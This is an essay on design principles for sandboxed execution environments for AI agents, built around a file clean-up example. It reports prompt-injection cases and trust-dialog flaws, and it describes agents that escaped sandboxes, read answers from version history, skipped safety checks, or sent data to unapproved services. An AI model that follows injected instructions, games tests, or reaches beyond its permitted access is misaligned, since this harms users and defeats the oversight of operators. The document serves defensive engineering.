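# Design criteria for safe execution environments for autonomous AI agents

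## What is an agent's execution environment, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model only produces text. Ordinary software, called the harness, sends the model text, carries out the action its reply specifies and sends back the result, repeating this until a reply specifies no further action. The agent's execution environment is everything that loop runs in: the harness, the tools, the sandbox (the confined place where code executes), the passwords and keys the agent can use, its routes to the network, and the rules, limits and records that apply to it.

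The environment matters more when an agent has more access, and agents' access has grown quickly. Anthropic reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that it now routinely gives its Claude models enough access to take down an internal company service, a level of access its engineers would have rejected outright a year earlier. People can trust an environment when they can say what an agent inside it cannot do, without having to predict what the model will try.

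### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company's shared storage is full, and a manager asks an agent to find the files that nobody has opened for a year, copy them to an archive, delete the originals and email the owners. The agent has tools to list, read, copy and delete files, to look up their owners, and to send email. The deletions and emails are hard to undo.

The harness begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. Codex builds a list of standing instructions, tool definitions, a message about the sandbox and when to ask permission, further instructions from several sources, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how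 much weight its content should have. The clean-up agent's list would hold the company's standing instructions, six tool descriptions and the manager's request.

The model then answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. For example, it might name the delete tool and give the path of an old budget. At this point the budget has not been deleted. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a runtime built around this gap between what the model proposes and what the host system authorises. The enforcement point is where software in that gap checks the proposal against a rule and can stop it. Designers can easily leave it out or apply it to only some of the tools. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol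 (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own limits. If the clean-up agent deletes files through an MCP tool, the Codex sandbox does not restrict the deletion.

If the check passes, the tool runs, and the sandbox, the credentials and the network routes determine what it can access. For example, a delete tool can remove any file in the company if it has an administrator's key, but only the files in one folder if its key is limited to that folder.

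Finally, the harness appends the tool's output to the context and calls the model again. The earlier text stays, so the context grows with every step. Past a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far. By the fortieth file, the model is working from listings, error messages and file contents at least as much as from the manager's request. The turn ends when the model sends a message instead of a tool call. A message such as "I archived 412 files and notified their owners" ends the turn even if it is false.

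### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by origin into user misuse, model misbehaviour and outside attackers. The manager might misuse the agent by carelessly pointing it at the wrong drive or by deliberately using it to get rid of a colleague's evidence. Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. For example, if the delete tool lacks permission to remove a few hundred files, the agent might find an administrator's password in an old script and use it to delete them. Anthropic has likewise seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Outside attackers can work through whatever the agent reads. In a prompt injection, for example, a contractor might leave a document on the shared drive that tells any archiving software to mail the folder to an outside address, and the agent might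 treat that line as an instruction.

A separate defence for each source would not work well, because all three end in the same tool calls. The checking software receives the same call to delete the budget whether the manager asked for it out of spite, the model misread a date or the model followed an instruction in a hidden line. The sources can also combine. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and post the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences look for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented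 this, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of reach.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". This approach does not stop harmful actions that the agent's permissions allow. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) put an external checker in front of a file-management agent much like the one above. In 1,350 sandbox trials, the agent removed no file outside its permitted scope, which confirms that the checker works as built more than it measures resistance to attack. But in 31 of 42 "deputy" trials, the experimenters induced the agent to delete files inside that scope. The name refers to a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds.

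### Steering and enforcement

An instruction to the clean-up agent never to delete anything from the legal folder is steering, because it changes what the model tends to do. Giving the agent a key that does not work in that folder is enforcement, which changes what the agent can do. Training is also steering, and Anthropic groups classifiers (models that flag suspect text or actions) with it because their verdicts are also probabilistic.

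Steering can be very effective. Anthropic reports that prompt injections in one benchmark succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. The second figure matters more for a storage drive where outsiders can keep leaving files. A Claude Code feature that automatically approves safer actions catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute, so about one in six gets through.

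Enforcement has a different weakness, since it applies only the rules somebody wrote down. *Agenra* (2026) presents a rule language for agents and a checker whose core functions are backed by mathematical proofs, but it acknowledges that the checker cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy. The proofs also don't help when a compromised directory returns the wrong address, because the clean-up agent would then mail its notice to a stranger without breaking any rule. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do (the agent's blast radius). Steering mostly reduces the chance of a failure, and only enforcement sets an upper limit on the damage.

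### The parts that must not fail

A ceiling holds only if the parts that impose it work. Security engineers call those parts the trusted computing base, meaning the components whose failure would break the security of the whole system. They are "trusted" in the sense that the system depends on them, whether or not they deserve that trust. For the clean-up agent, the trusted computing base includes the operating system, the sandbox, the file of rules and the software that checks each call.

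*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the model outside this base and does not assume it will behave well. Many existing systems place the model inside it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain why this is a problem: a checker that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find, and nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a rule. They think it may be impossible to build a provable defence on such a base.

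The environment's boundary is also hard to draw. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents under internal evaluation ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but they shared a service that supplied software packages and could make outgoing requests on their behalf. The agents used it to pass messages between runs and reach the internet, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The package service was part of the security boundary, and its weakness let the agents bypass the sandboxes' restrictions.

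The standard design for the part of an execution environment that checks an agent's actions is the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. Anderson (1972) proposed it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on shared computers whose users could write their own programs. A barrier around such a computer could not stop a malicious user who already had legitimate access, and an agent is in much the same position. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analysed and tested. Later accounts explicitly add a fourth requirement, that nothing may bypass it.

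For the clean-up agent, "always invoked" means that the check runs on every deletion. The check is not "tamper-proof" if the agent can write to the folder that holds the rules. Bypass is the most likely failure in practice. For example, the delete tool may check every call, while a command line lets the agent delete the same files directly. *AgentKernel* (2026) lists common ways around the check, including leftover credentials, direct connections to tools, and file paths that avoid the checked route.

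Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show why a monitor's size matters. The hardware kept each program within its own memory, but the operating system suspended that check while acting on a program's behalf. The operating system could itself be treated as the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

Recent designs claim the same properties. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gateway that runs as a separate process, forms the only path between the model and its MCP tools, and applies four layers of deterministic checks, any of which can refuse a call. The claim depends on the gateway being the only path, and a command line with network access would give the same agent a second one.

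### Four principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight design principles for what such a monitor should check and how. Engineers still treat them as the canonical list, and *Principles*, a university lecture (Levchenko, 2017), reproduces the page where they appear. Four of them matter most for agents.

Least privilege means that every program runs with the smallest set of permissions that will do the job. This limits the damage an accident can do to what those permissions allow. The clean-up agent, for example, needs to know when someone last opened each file, but it doesn't need to read the contents. The principle is harder to apply to agents because permissions that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues. An agent that can both read files and send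 mail can send the company's files to anyone.

Under fail-safe defaults, an agent has no access except where someone has granted it. This makes mistakes in the permissions easier to notice. If an administrator lists the folders where the agent may delete files and forgets one, the agent is blocked there and someone complains. If the administrator instead lists the folders where deletion is forbidden and forgets payroll, the agent can delete payroll records, and nobody may notice until they need them.

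Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, during start-up and recovery as well as normal running. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because that result may be out of date. For example, a file may qualify for deletion at nine, but its owner may open it at ten. Three of the flaws in Claude Code that outsiders reported to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026 show why start-up checks matter, since they involved code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, the program read the settings in a freshly downloaded project and ran an attacker's command from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends the principle to every step of the agent's reasoning loop.

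Economy of mechanism means keeping a design small and simple enough for people to check by reading the code line by line. They have to check it this way because ordinary users do not try forbidden routes, so ordinary use will not reveal a flaw that lets someone in. This is consistent with Anthropic's experience, in which the widely used isolation software in its products held up and the part that failed was a network filter the company had written itself. A reference monitor needs both simplicity and complete mediation, but Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that these two principles had "failed to thrive" while least privilege had become a staple of security practice.

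### What is new about agents

Anderson already assumed that users would run programs nobody had inspected, but he could also assume that each program acted for an identified user. But an agent's program takes shape step by step as it runs, and some of the text that shapes it comes from people other than its user.

This makes the rules hard to write in advance. A phone app has fixed code, and its developer can declare its permissions at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right permissions for an agent depend on a request that nobody knows until the user makes it. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site where programmers host code. The agent needs only access to that issue and permission to write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change, but the agent's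 context already holds text from the site that a stranger may have written. Wiping the context is safe, but it also discards the agent's work.

It also rules out the simple fix of forbidding agents to follow instructions they come across. Say the clean-up agent finds a note in one folder that reads "Legal hold, keep until 2031" and a note in another that reads "Obsolete, delete without telling the owners". It should follow the first note but probably not the second, yet both reach the model as file contents through the same tool. A web browser that loads outside code can at least check the address it came from and run it under restrictions. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, agents have no dependable equivalent of either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that attempts to mark some text as instruction and the rest as data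 impose a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. The agency suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

An environment for such a deputy has to stay safe when the model follows the wrong instruction, and has to give people a way of finding out what it did. As plain requirements:

1. A person can read everything that instructs the agent.
2. The agent can reach only what its present task needs.
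3. Software outside the model checks every action before it takes effect, and the agent can neither avoid the check nor alter it.
4. Limits on steps, time and money hold even when the model ignores them.
5. Evidence other than the agent's own report settles whether it did the task.
6. When a check breaks or gives no answer, the system does what its designers chose in advance, and for dangerous actions that means refusing.
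7. People can reverse wrong or half-finished work, or offset what they cannot reverse.
8. An outsider can test all of this without taking the operator's word for it.

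## Can a person read everything that instructs the agent?

The manager's request to the clean-up agent is one sentence long, but seven other kinds of text can change what the agent does.

| Source | Who can write it | When it loads | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness's maker and the company running the agent | At the start of a run | Administrators |
| Project instruction files | Anyone who can edit the folder | When the agent opens the folder | Whoever happens to open the file |
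| Skills | Their publisher, often a stranger | When a task calls for one | Perhaps the person who installed it |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's provider | When the harness connects to the tool | Almost nobody |
| Saved memory | The agent, and users who tell it things | At the start of later runs | Almost nobody |
| Summaries of earlier steps | A model | When the context fills up | Almost nobody |
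| Retrieved text | Anyone who can put a file where the agent will look | When a tool returns it | Often nobody before the agent does |

A skill is a package of written instructions for a particular job, such as moving files to a certain archive service. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a format in which a header gives the skill's name and when to use it, the body holds the instructions, and scripts and reference files can load while the agent works. Someone who reads only the main file before installing a skill may miss part of what the agent will receive.

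*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) analysed 157 skills confirmed as malicious and found 84.2% of their 632 vulnerabilities in the plain-language instructions, where a careful reader might notice them. Confirmed cases are rare overall, since the 157 came from a collection of 98,380, according to *SKILLLITE* (2026). But malicious skills can cluster, and *SKILLLITE* cites a Cisco figure of more than 800 that one campaign planted in a single registry, about a fifth of its contents. Reading the instructions alone would still miss some problems, because *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found that the odds of a vulnerability are 2.12 times as high in skills that bundle scripts.

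Saved memory is harder to review because the agent writes it as it works. Microsoft describes a case from its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates incidents in cloud systems. The agent had instructions to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent went ahead with the shutdown because it remembered a similar situation in which one had been safe. When several people share an agent, one of them can teach it something that affects everyone else. If a colleague tells the clean-up agent in March that files from the Lisbon office are always safe to delete, the manager's run in June may load that as fact. Anthropic points out that an attacker's text, once in memory, is also loaded each time the agent starts.

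Summaries can contain instructions that no person gave. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The model that summarises the conversation records the next step as sending the list of films, and the agent sends every title it found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Once the summary replaces the conversation, the agent cannot distinguish a plan the summariser invented from something the environment established. The paper also surveys 29 summariser prompts from widely used agent systems, most of which include instructions to record decisions and next steps.

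### What inspection requires

To inspect the clean-up agent's instructions, a person first needs a complete list of their sources: the standing instructions, six tool descriptions, an archiving skill with its scripts, the memory file, any instruction files on the shared drive and the manager's request. The list should include sources that are empty, because an empty memory file can fill up between runs.

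Each entry needs an owner, a version and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that software computes from the text. A publisher can change a file without changing its version number, but the hash will differ if even one character has changed. The harness can then hold back the new text until someone has seen what changed and approved it. It should also load nothing from a source that nobody has accepted.

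These checks do little to help if the agent can edit its own instructions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking an agent from changing any of its configuration files, even with the user's approval, and allowing only edits the user makes by hand. That rule cannot apply to memory, because the agent writes most of it. Instead, a person could review new memory entries before a later run loads them.

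Nobody can approve retrieved text in advance, because the agent's job is to look through files that nobody has sorted. Anthropic notes that even an audited GitHub connector can load a README file containing an attacker's instructions. The harness can scan retrieved text, label its source, and save the exact context behind each decision. If a payroll file disappears, an administrator can then read the text the model had just before it proposed the deletion. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that each context also carry a manifest listing the rules in force, the rules that reached the model, and their hashes.

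A drawback of a full record is that it also preserves any secrets the agent came across. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's password in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored a copy in memory with a reminder to leave it alone. The password was then in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it, which would also keep them out of a saved context.

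### Settings that took effect too early

The start-up flaws in Claude Code arose because a project can include its own settings, and everyone who downloads the project gets them. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed three ways the prompt asking users whether they trust a new folder failed to protect them.

The first used hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points in a session. Donenfeld and Vanunu put a harmless hook in a test project and clicked "Yes, proceed". The command ran immediately, although the dialog had given them the impression that Claude Code would ask again first. The second used the project's list of MCP servers, each with a command to start it. Another setting in the same project could approve those servers in advance, so the command ran while the trust question was still on the screen. In the third, a setting redirected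 Claude Code's traffic to an address the attacker chose. Claude Code sent the user's API key there before the user had answered the trust question. That key gives access to a paid account and possibly to a team's shared files.

Anthropic fixed the three flaws between August and December 2025. It rewrote the warning, made MCP servers wait for approval regardless of the project's settings, and stopped Claude Code from sending any request to its servers before the user confirms trust. It generally advises against reading or executing a project's configuration until the user has accepted the folder. The mistake is easy to repeat, since Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* documents other settings that ran code before the trust dialog appeared.

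In Donenfeld and Vanunu's test, the hook ran after they had agreed to a dialog, so delaying it until they agreed would not have been enough. The dialog did not make clear what agreeing would allow. If the clean-up agent opens a shared folder that contains an instruction file and a start-up command, the manager should see both before deciding, and neither should have any effect until the manager has decided.

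### Tools that change after approval

Microsoft reports that an MCP server connected to its agent could silently widen its contract (what the server offers to do and on what terms) after the company had approved it. The protocol could not detect the change. Microsoft says it has since fixed the problem in its own system.

*ETDI* (2025) explains why an ordinary client (the software that connects an agent to the server) misses such a change. The client often identifies an approved tool by name and typically does not fetch the full definition again to compare it before each use. In the paper's example, a user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper daily. The provider later modifies the tool to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the matches, but keeps the same name and version number, so the user is not asked to approve it again. *MCP-38* (2026) also reports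 that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Many of these cases involve rewritten descriptions, which may just be better documentation. The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying because neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, although Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine.

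The census gives less information about the text that reaches the model, because the registry does not store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared tools across versions and found that providers had later modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Malicious instructions seem much rarer than changes to tools. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, though the scan looked for known patterns and would miss disguised ones.

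The usual remedy is pinning: the client records exactly what the user approved and refuses or flags anything different. Kraishan recommends pinning the server's host and the hash of its software, and asking for fresh consent when the host changes. Asking about every change would probably tire users. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. According to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), checking only servers with a history of changes would miss changes in others. The paper recommends tying each review to the exact text reviewed and periodically checking the whole collection.

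Pinning works best for a tool that runs on the company's own machines, where the code cannot change unnoticed. For a remote tool, the client can pin the description but not the software behind it. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to 16 MCP servers over 77 days. From day 22 onward, the same seven tools responded differently than at the start, though no server's recorded version changed. The clean-up agent's archive service could start keeping files for 30 days instead of seven years without changing the text the manager approved.

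### How a rule gets lost in the context

A rule can load correctly and still be missing when the agent needs it. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three ways this happens. Suppose the manager tells the clean-up agent, "Don't delete anything in this folder unless its owner has agreed." In eviction, the rule drops out of the context. In semantic weakening, it survives in a form that permits more than the original, such as "check with owners where appropriate". In misbinding, the wording survives but applies to the wrong thing. For example, the agent may have moved to another folder, so that "this folder" now protects the wrong files.

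Santos-Grueiro measured how full a context has to be before this happens. The measure is a ratio called pressure:

pressure = length of the material competing for space ÷ space left for it

The space left excludes the system prompt, tool descriptions, final request, active rules and room for the model's answer. If 300 pages of file listings must fit into 150 pages of space, the pressure is 2. Santos-Grueiro took recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, placed a rule in different positions, and calculated whether the rule would remain as pressure rose.

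A rule in the protected system position survived at every pressure tested. A rule in the ordinary history, where an instruction typed during a conversation would sit, fared much worse. One AutoGen setting, which keeps only as much text as fits a token limit, preserved the rule in 15% of cases at a pressure of 0.5 and in none from 0.75 upward. An OpenHands setting that summarises older text preserved it up to 0.75 but weakened it in every case from 1 upward. Misbinding gave the weakest signal of the three.

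These figures describe what the software does when space runs out, not how often that happens. The highest pressure in the original recordings was only 0.113. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks long enough to need summarising, a process called compaction. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Models varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

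Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the users' feature requirements but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. The agent can often recover a lost requirement from the files it has already written, but a prohibition such as "leave the legal folder alone" may exist only in the conversation.

Whether losing a rule leads to harm depends on the situation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule and later asked for something the rule forbade, such as emailing a document outside the company. No model broke the rule while its full text was in the context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs. On the five models where a separate judge checked the summaries, the models broke the rule in 0% of runs when the summary kept it and 38% when it did not. The model that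 wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek's model. An outsider can deliberately cause a rule to be lost by planting an instruction to leave it out of the summary.

Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe proposals in 90 runs, but the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of them. Zero out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%, so the result may not contradict Chen's. The tests also differed: Chen ended with a direct request for the forbidden action, while Santos-Grueiro ended with a neutral request and left clues to the policy in the tool descriptions. The clean-up agent's situation is closer to Chen's test when someone asks it to delete a protected file, and closer to Santos-Grueiro's when someone only tells it to finish the job.

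Chen repaired this by re-inserting the exact rule after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens (words or parts of words) and returned violations to zero in the main test. In Chen's comparison of placements, a rule in a preserved system message lost none of its effect. Re-insertion fails if the rules no longer fit in the context. In 25 of Santos-Grueiro's 48 overload cases, re-inserting the active rules left the system running with an incomplete set. A prior check that the whole set would fit stopped all 25. Software that enforces a rule outside the context avoids the problem for any rule it can express.

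### Plans that software can check

A stronger approach is to have the model write its plan as a short program, so that software can check the steps before any of them run. The clean-up plan might look like this:

```
files = find_files(unopened_days=365, skip=["Legal"])
for f in files:
    receipt = copy_to_archive(f)
    delete(receipt)
    email(owner_of(f), template="archived")
```

The program is typed, so each step accepts only certain kinds of input. The delete step accepts only an archive receipt, and only the copy step can produce one. Software can therefore reject any plan that deletes a file without archiving it first. The email step accepts only a file's owner and a fixed message, so a hidden line in a document cannot redirect the mail. A manager could also read these five lines more easily than 40 pages of conversation.

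The drawback is that the plan cannot adapt to unexpected information. This plan never reads a file's contents, so it would archive and delete a document marked "Legal hold". The company could add a step that reads such notes, but then a stranger's text could again influence what gets deleted. Or the agent could stop and submit a new plan, but someone or something would have to check that one too. Microsoft observes that an agent can change its plan between any two tool calls, so approving only the first plan leaves later plans unchecked.

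*From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Arbiter-K, that keeps more of that flexibility by checking one instruction at a time. Arbiter-K records the type of each proposed tool call (read, write or execute) and labels the data involved by confidentiality and trustworthiness. It also tracks which earlier inputs led to the call, and can block one that, for example, combines confidential data with an untrusted source. In tests on two agent frameworks, Arbiter-K stopped 76% to 95% of unsafe actions, while the frameworks' own safeguards stopped fewer than 9%. It still let through between one in 20 and one in four unsafe actions. On one framework it also blocked just under 6% of harmless operations, so the clean-up agent would sometimes stop for no good reason.

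### Whether readable instructions predict behaviour

Someone could read every instruction and still not know what the agent will do. Salle and colleagues found that agents in their program-building test began cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. Chen's models all obeyed visible rules, but they faced a single request that conflicted with a single rule, whereas Salle's agents had hours of difficult work in which cheating was a shortcut. Santos-Grueiro's agents behaved safely even when their rule was missing.

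Reading a skill may not reveal its risks either. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) ran 633 real skill files on several agents, and about a quarter of the 2,963 runs reached a path that the researchers had identified as vulnerable. In those runs, the skills' ordinary instructions led the agents to use content that an attacker could control and that a person reading the skill might never see. The study does not classify these skills as malicious.

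The objection is right that reading an agent's instructions doesn't reliably predict what it will do, so a company should not give the clean-up agent wider access because its instructions read well. Inspection can still show whether the text in use is the text someone approved, who was able to write each part, and whether a rule was present when the agent made a particular decision. The company can use its records of these facts to work out what to fix, but an outsider would need cryptographic proof to rely on them.

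Suppose the agent deletes a file from the legal folder. If the saved context shows that a summary omitted the rule, the company can move the rule to the system message and check that it stays there. If the rule was intact, repeating it more firmly is unlikely to be enough, and the company should remove the agent's permission to delete files there.

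## What should the agent be unable to reach?

Taking away the clean-up agent's permission to delete legal files works only if the agent has no other way to reach them. Suppose it writes a script to compare the dates on 40,000 files. The script can access everything that the account running it can. Software that checks tool calls can inspect the command that starts the script, but as NVIDIA points out, it can't see or control what the script does after that. So the limits have to come from whatever separates the running code from the rest of the machine.

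### Four ways to separate code from its host

To open files, send data or start other programs, a program must make requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main types of sandbox differ in which kernel handles those requests.

A process sandbox runs the code on the host's kernel, with rules that block actions such as writing outside one folder. A container also uses the host's kernel, but gives the code its own view of files, processes and network, usually from a packaged image of the software it needs. With both, a flaw in the shared kernel can expose the host. gVisor's developers, who offer an alternative, describe code restricted only by kernel rules as "one system call away from host compromise".

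gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles the sandboxed code's system calls with its own rewritten version of Linux. It never passes a call straight through to the host, and it runs under tight restrictions itself. An attacker would have to break both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that gives the code its own complete Linux kernel, which the processor's virtualisation features keep separate from the host's.

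The start-up times below come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), but the paper's own measurements cover only its process sandbox and a version of Docker, the most familiar container software. *Firecracker*, which describes the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, reports a similar start-up time for microVMs, under 125 ms, with less than 5 MB of extra memory.

| Type | What the code still shares with the host | Start-up | Main inconvenience |
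|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, except for requests the rules forbid | 6–30 ms | Someone has to fit the rules to each program |
| Container | The kernel | About 300 ms | Someone has to build and maintain images |
| gVisor | A short list of system calls that gVisor makes itself | About 200 ms | Some Linux features are missing or behave differently |
| MicroVM | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | About 100 ms | Files, network ports and settings need extra work to share |

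A delay of a few tenths of a second in starting a sandbox matters for a coding agent, which according to Wang and Zheng may start dozens of short programs a minute, but not for a clean-up that takes an hour. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a system that avoids the delay by keeping a pool of sandboxes already running, so that each session can have a fresh one. Reusing a sandbox for several people would also save time, but what one person leaves behind could affect the next person's run.

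gVisor also slows some work once the code is running. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no cost for pure computation and noticeable costs for programs that make many system calls or handle many small files. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and 20% to 40% to reading files in sequence. Waiting for the model took 500 to 3,000 ms each time, so nobody would notice the difference in most tasks, although an agent that reads through a whole shared drive might be an exception.

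Compatibility with gVisor seems to be a manageable problem. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 programming tests in both gVisor and ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in containers. After the engineers fixed the problems they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%. They preferred gVisor to microVMs partly because, by their account, microVMs need whole physical machines, which cost more.

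Engineers disagree about which barrier is strongest. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, rather than their own process sandbox, for hostile code from many customers. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer, because a virtual machine also depends on complicated software on the host.

Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38%) ran them in a sandbox. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked repeating their setup, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it. The survey was an informal one of the author's contacts and fellow students, a third of whom worked in security, so sandboxes are probably less common among users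 in general.

### Files

None of these barriers protects anything the company deliberately makes available inside the sandbox. If that includes the payroll folder, the clean-up agent can delete payroll records, however strong the microVM is.

An agent needs separate rules for reading and writing files, because read access determines what it can leak and write access determines what it can damage. NVIDIA treats blocking writes outside the agent's working folder as mandatory, because files elsewhere can control how the user's other programs behave. It also recommends blocking reads outside the folder, except for specific files a task requires.

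Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, lets users share a folder in one of three modes: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The clean-up agent could be allowed to delete files on the shared drive but not in the archive, since it only needs to add files there and the archive soon holds the only copy. The archive should also keep old versions, because an agent that can write to a file can presumably erase its contents. Anthropic adds that software has to follow any shortcut to its real location before checking whether access is allowed. Otherwise a shortcut inside a shared folder could lead to a file outside it.

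The sandbox restricts a program while it runs, but not what happens to its files afterwards. If the clean-up agent saves a script in a folder, and the company's backup server runs every script in that folder at midnight, the agent's script will run with the backup server's access. For the same reason, NVIDIA wants agents kept away from their own configuration files, even inside the working folder, because the harness often runs the commands in those files outside the sandbox.

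The company therefore needs to treat anything an agent writes as suspiciously as a file from a stranger. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can hold an agent's changes separately until someone accepts or discards them, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that determines file by file which changes may leave it. Both let the company check changes before releasing them, but the reviewer still has to recognise a dangerous file.

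### Network access

Denying egress by default means that code in the sandbox can reach only the outside addresses that someone has put on a list. Microsoft learned the value of this when it asked its Azure SRE Agent to interpret a screenshot in an alert. The agent had no tool for reading images, so it found a free public text-recognition service online, sent it the picture and read back the text. The picture was a test image, but a customer's data could have left the same way. The agent's prompt told it not to do this, but nothing between the agent and the network could block the request.

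Microsoft says that the redesigned agent blocks outbound traffic by default, at a boundary the model cannot change. But Microsoft's product documentation, *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, states that the agent can reach any endpoint on the internet unless the customer chooses a stricter mode, and recommends the strictest one for production. Even in that mode, according to Microsoft's *Network Controls*, traffic through connectors (ready-made links to other services) travels over the public internet instead of the customer's own network. The engineering article and the documentation may describe different layers of the system, but a customer who keeps the default setting shouldn't assume the agent can no longer send that screenshot.

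Lists of permitted addresses also take work to maintain. Services such as GitHub change their IP addresses often, and an agent stops working when its list is out of date. Microsoft offers settings that let some kinds of traffic bypass the customer's firewall until the list is updated, and describes them as a temporary aid.

The list of permitted addresses has to be enforced outside the agent's own process. InfoQ (2026) reports that in Azure's sandboxes, the proxy (a relay that all outgoing traffic passes through) blocks calls to unlisted addresses even if the rules inside the sandbox permit them.

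Some tasks need both private files and network access, a combination that makes leaks possible. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting these tasks into stages with different permissions. In the clean-up, the first stage could read each document to check for a legal hold, without network access, and pass only "keep" or "archive" to a second stage that sends the emails. A hostile document could still cause a wrong answer in the first stage, but it could not cause the file's contents to leak as long as the second stage accepts only those two words.

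### What an allowed destination allows

Claude Cowork's list of permitted addresses included api.anthropic.com, because the product cannot work without Anthropic's models. Anthropic describes how an outsider showed that an attacker could leak a user's files through this address. A malicious document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files in the folder to that account. The outgoing proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

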